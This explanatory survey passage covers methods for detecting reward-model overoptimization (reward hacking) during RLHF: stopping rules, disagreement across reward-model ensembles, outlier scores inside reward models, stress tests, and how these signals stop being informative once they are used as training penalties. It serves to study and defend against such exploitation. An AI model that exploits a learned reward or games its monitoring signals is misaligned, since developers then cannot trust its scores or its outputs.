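Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random environments of up to 512 states, with 30,400 data points in all. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle between the learned and true rewards was small. Since the true reward never fell in about four fifths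 of the experiments, the rule makes sense mainly when a decline would be unacceptable.

The guarantee no longer holds if $\theta$ is set too low, and the result can then be as bad as training without any rule. The correlation between learned reward and true score on the starting policy's outputs is not a safe substitute for $\theta$, because the angle also depends on situations the starting policy rarely reaches. Movement is also hard to measure. A language model's "situation" is all the text so far, so nobody can list every coordinate, and estimates from sampled outputs may be noisy and take a lot of compute.

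### Disagreement among reward models

If several reward models learn from the same labels but make different mistakes, they should disagree most about outputs unlike their training data. A developer can score each output with all $k$ models and average the variance

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(r_i - \bar r\bigr)^2$$

over a batch, then stop when it has grown by a chosen factor.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tracked this variance with five reward models of 44 million parameters each that differed only in random seed. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters trained for 3,000 steps on their average score. The variance almost tripled with correct labels. When 25% of the labels were wrong, it started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times. Neither this paper nor Eisenstein and colleagues used disagreement to decide when to stop, so there is no tested threshold.

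The raw variance can be misleading because each reward model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. If one model scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, the variance between the models is 25 for each answer, yet they agree on which answer is better and by how much. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each labeled pair towards a sum of zero. They also measured agreement with rank correlations, which ignore such constants, using five outputs per prompt every 2,000 steps. But these correlations can be lower when the outputs cover only a narrow range of scores, an effect called range restriction.

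Errors that all the reward models share are more serious because they cause no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found several that persisted in ensembles. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual consistency and too long when it rewarded general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In each case, all the models would have given these flawed outputs high scores. It therefore makes sense to collect labels for outputs whose scores differ widely between models, but similar scores are only weak evidence that the run is going well.

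### Outliers inside the reward model

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of exploitation in a reward model's internal representation of each output. They trained the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses an output into a short list of numbers and penalizes any information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. Outputs that GPT-4 judged overoptimized tended to lie far from the starting model's outputs in this compressed space.

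Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures that distance. An algorithm sorts the current policy's outputs into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and $d_i$ is the distance from the center of cluster $i$ to the nearest output of the starting model. Then

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of outputs in the cluster. If 90 outputs form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 10 form one at a distance of 6, the CSI is 45 + 60 = 105. If 30 more outputs move to the distant cluster, it rises to 270.

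In a run with a 7-billion-parameter policy and an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues found that sudden jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers in all 16 sets of prompts they checked. Their stopping rule divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes and ends the run if the ratio exceeds 10. The appendix that describes the rule includes no runs stopped by it, so the rule's effect on the true score is unknown.

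The ratio detects sudden jumps well but steady growth poorly. If the CSI doubled at every evaluation, the ratio would not pass 10 until the eleventh, when the CSI would be 2,048 times its starting value. A fixed upper limit, set from healthy runs, would be a sensible addition.

The method also depends on the bottleneck, since outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to overoptimized outputs. A developer can still train the policy on an ordinary reward model and use a separate one with a bottleneck only for monitoring, as in the run where the CSI jumped. Even then, an outlier is only an unusual output. GPT-4 was instructed to look for excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the experiments show less about subtler exploitation or about outputs that are unusual because they are better.

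In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the CSI with the share of outputs that are statistical outliers. They measure each output's distance from the average starting output, adjusted for how much the starting outputs vary in each direction, and typically flag an output if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. This share is easier to interpret than the CSI. If the starting outputs are normally distributed, about 1% are flagged before training, so a later share of 20% is a clear change.

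### Stress tests of the reward model

A stress test changes an output in a known way and checks whether its score changes as it should. Removing an answer's headings, compliments and repeated disclaimers should barely lower the score, while replacing a correct number with a wrong one should lower it a lot. Stiennon and colleagues' "What should I do?" test was a simple version of this.

A developer could use this as a stopping rule by repeating the same edits on outputs from each checkpoint and stopping where the learned reward of the edited outputs peaks. Suppose the learned reward has risen by 1.0 at one checkpoint, and removing the decoration lowers it by 0.2. At a later checkpoint the reward has risen by 2.0, and the same edit lowers it by 1.5. The gain without decoration has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so the later training improved the decoration and probably made the rest of the answers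 slightly worse.

The edits can cause errors. A rewriting model may delete useful content or produce odd text that the reward model scores lower for unrelated reasons. Making the same edits to the starting policy's outputs gives a baseline, and people can check a sample of the rewrites for lost content.

A stress test covers only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. It can confirm a suspected exploit with little effort and without a true score for the whole run, but a policy may learn an exploit that none of the test's edits cover. The tests work best when their designers keep reading outputs and add an edit for each new pattern they find.

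### When the stopping signal is optimized

All of these signals become less informative once they affect training. In the ensemble experiments, when a penalty for disagreement was subtracted from the reward, the variance grew by about 20%, compared with 2.5 times without the penalty. The penalty reduced overoptimization, but without an additional KL penalty some remained, and an alarm set to go off when disagreement doubled would have missed it.

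The 2025 outlier method has the same weakness, because the researchers also use the distance from the starting outputs as a training penalty. Training should then produce few outliers whether or not the remaining outputs are good. Google's accidental penalty similarly made written reasoning unreliable as a diagnostic.

Such penalties can still be worth using because they often improve the policy, but a developer who trains with one needs a different signal for deciding when to stop. For example, if the reward uses an ensemble, the developer could use a judge from another model family or human labels not used for training to decide when to stop.

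Choosing among checkpoints is a weaker form of optimization, but it still overstates the score more as the number of candidates grows. With 20 checkpoints from each of 10 runs, there are 200 candidates, and the largest of 200 independent errors averages 2.75 standard errors, compared with 1.87 for 20. In the earlier example, the overstatement would grow from 5.3 points to 7.8. The simplest protection is to reserve one test set for a single use at the end.

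### Stopping or collecting new labels

A developer whose true score has peaked can also retrain the reward model on fresh labels and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model each time, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Bigl(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Bigr) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

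The last term, $b\,d\log k$, is the improvement over a single round. In the earlier invented run with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the true score peaked at about 1.8 when $d$ was 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 2.5 to that score. The formula also implies that the highest reachable score is proportional to $k$, which can't hold indefinitely.

The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances measured in $d$ add up. The second assumption fails if later rounds move the policy in different directions, since two moves at right angles leave it closer to its starting point than the same two moves in a straight line. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to break down when rounds become very short, and they did not test the prediction.

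*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured the effect of four rounds of RLHF, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps, in most cases with eight random seeds. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

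Those shrinking gains suggest that the assumptions are too optimistic. If each round continued from the last policy and covered the same distance, constant $a$ and $b$ would predict an equal gain every time. The gains may fall short because the easiest improvements come first, which would lower $a$ in later rounds.

How developers combine rounds also matters. Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, and continuing the policy while using sampled labels was the worst combination in the study.

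New labels are most useful before the policy consistently exploits the learned reward. After that point, a developer can return to a checkpoint from before the decline, add labels on the exploited outputs to the existing data, and train again from there. This takes more work than stopping, and another round of labeling is harder to justify as the gains shrink. Stopping rules based on the learned reward or on disagreement need new baselines after each round. A held-out true score stays comparable across rounds, so it is the best way to tell whether the last round's gains justified the added labels.
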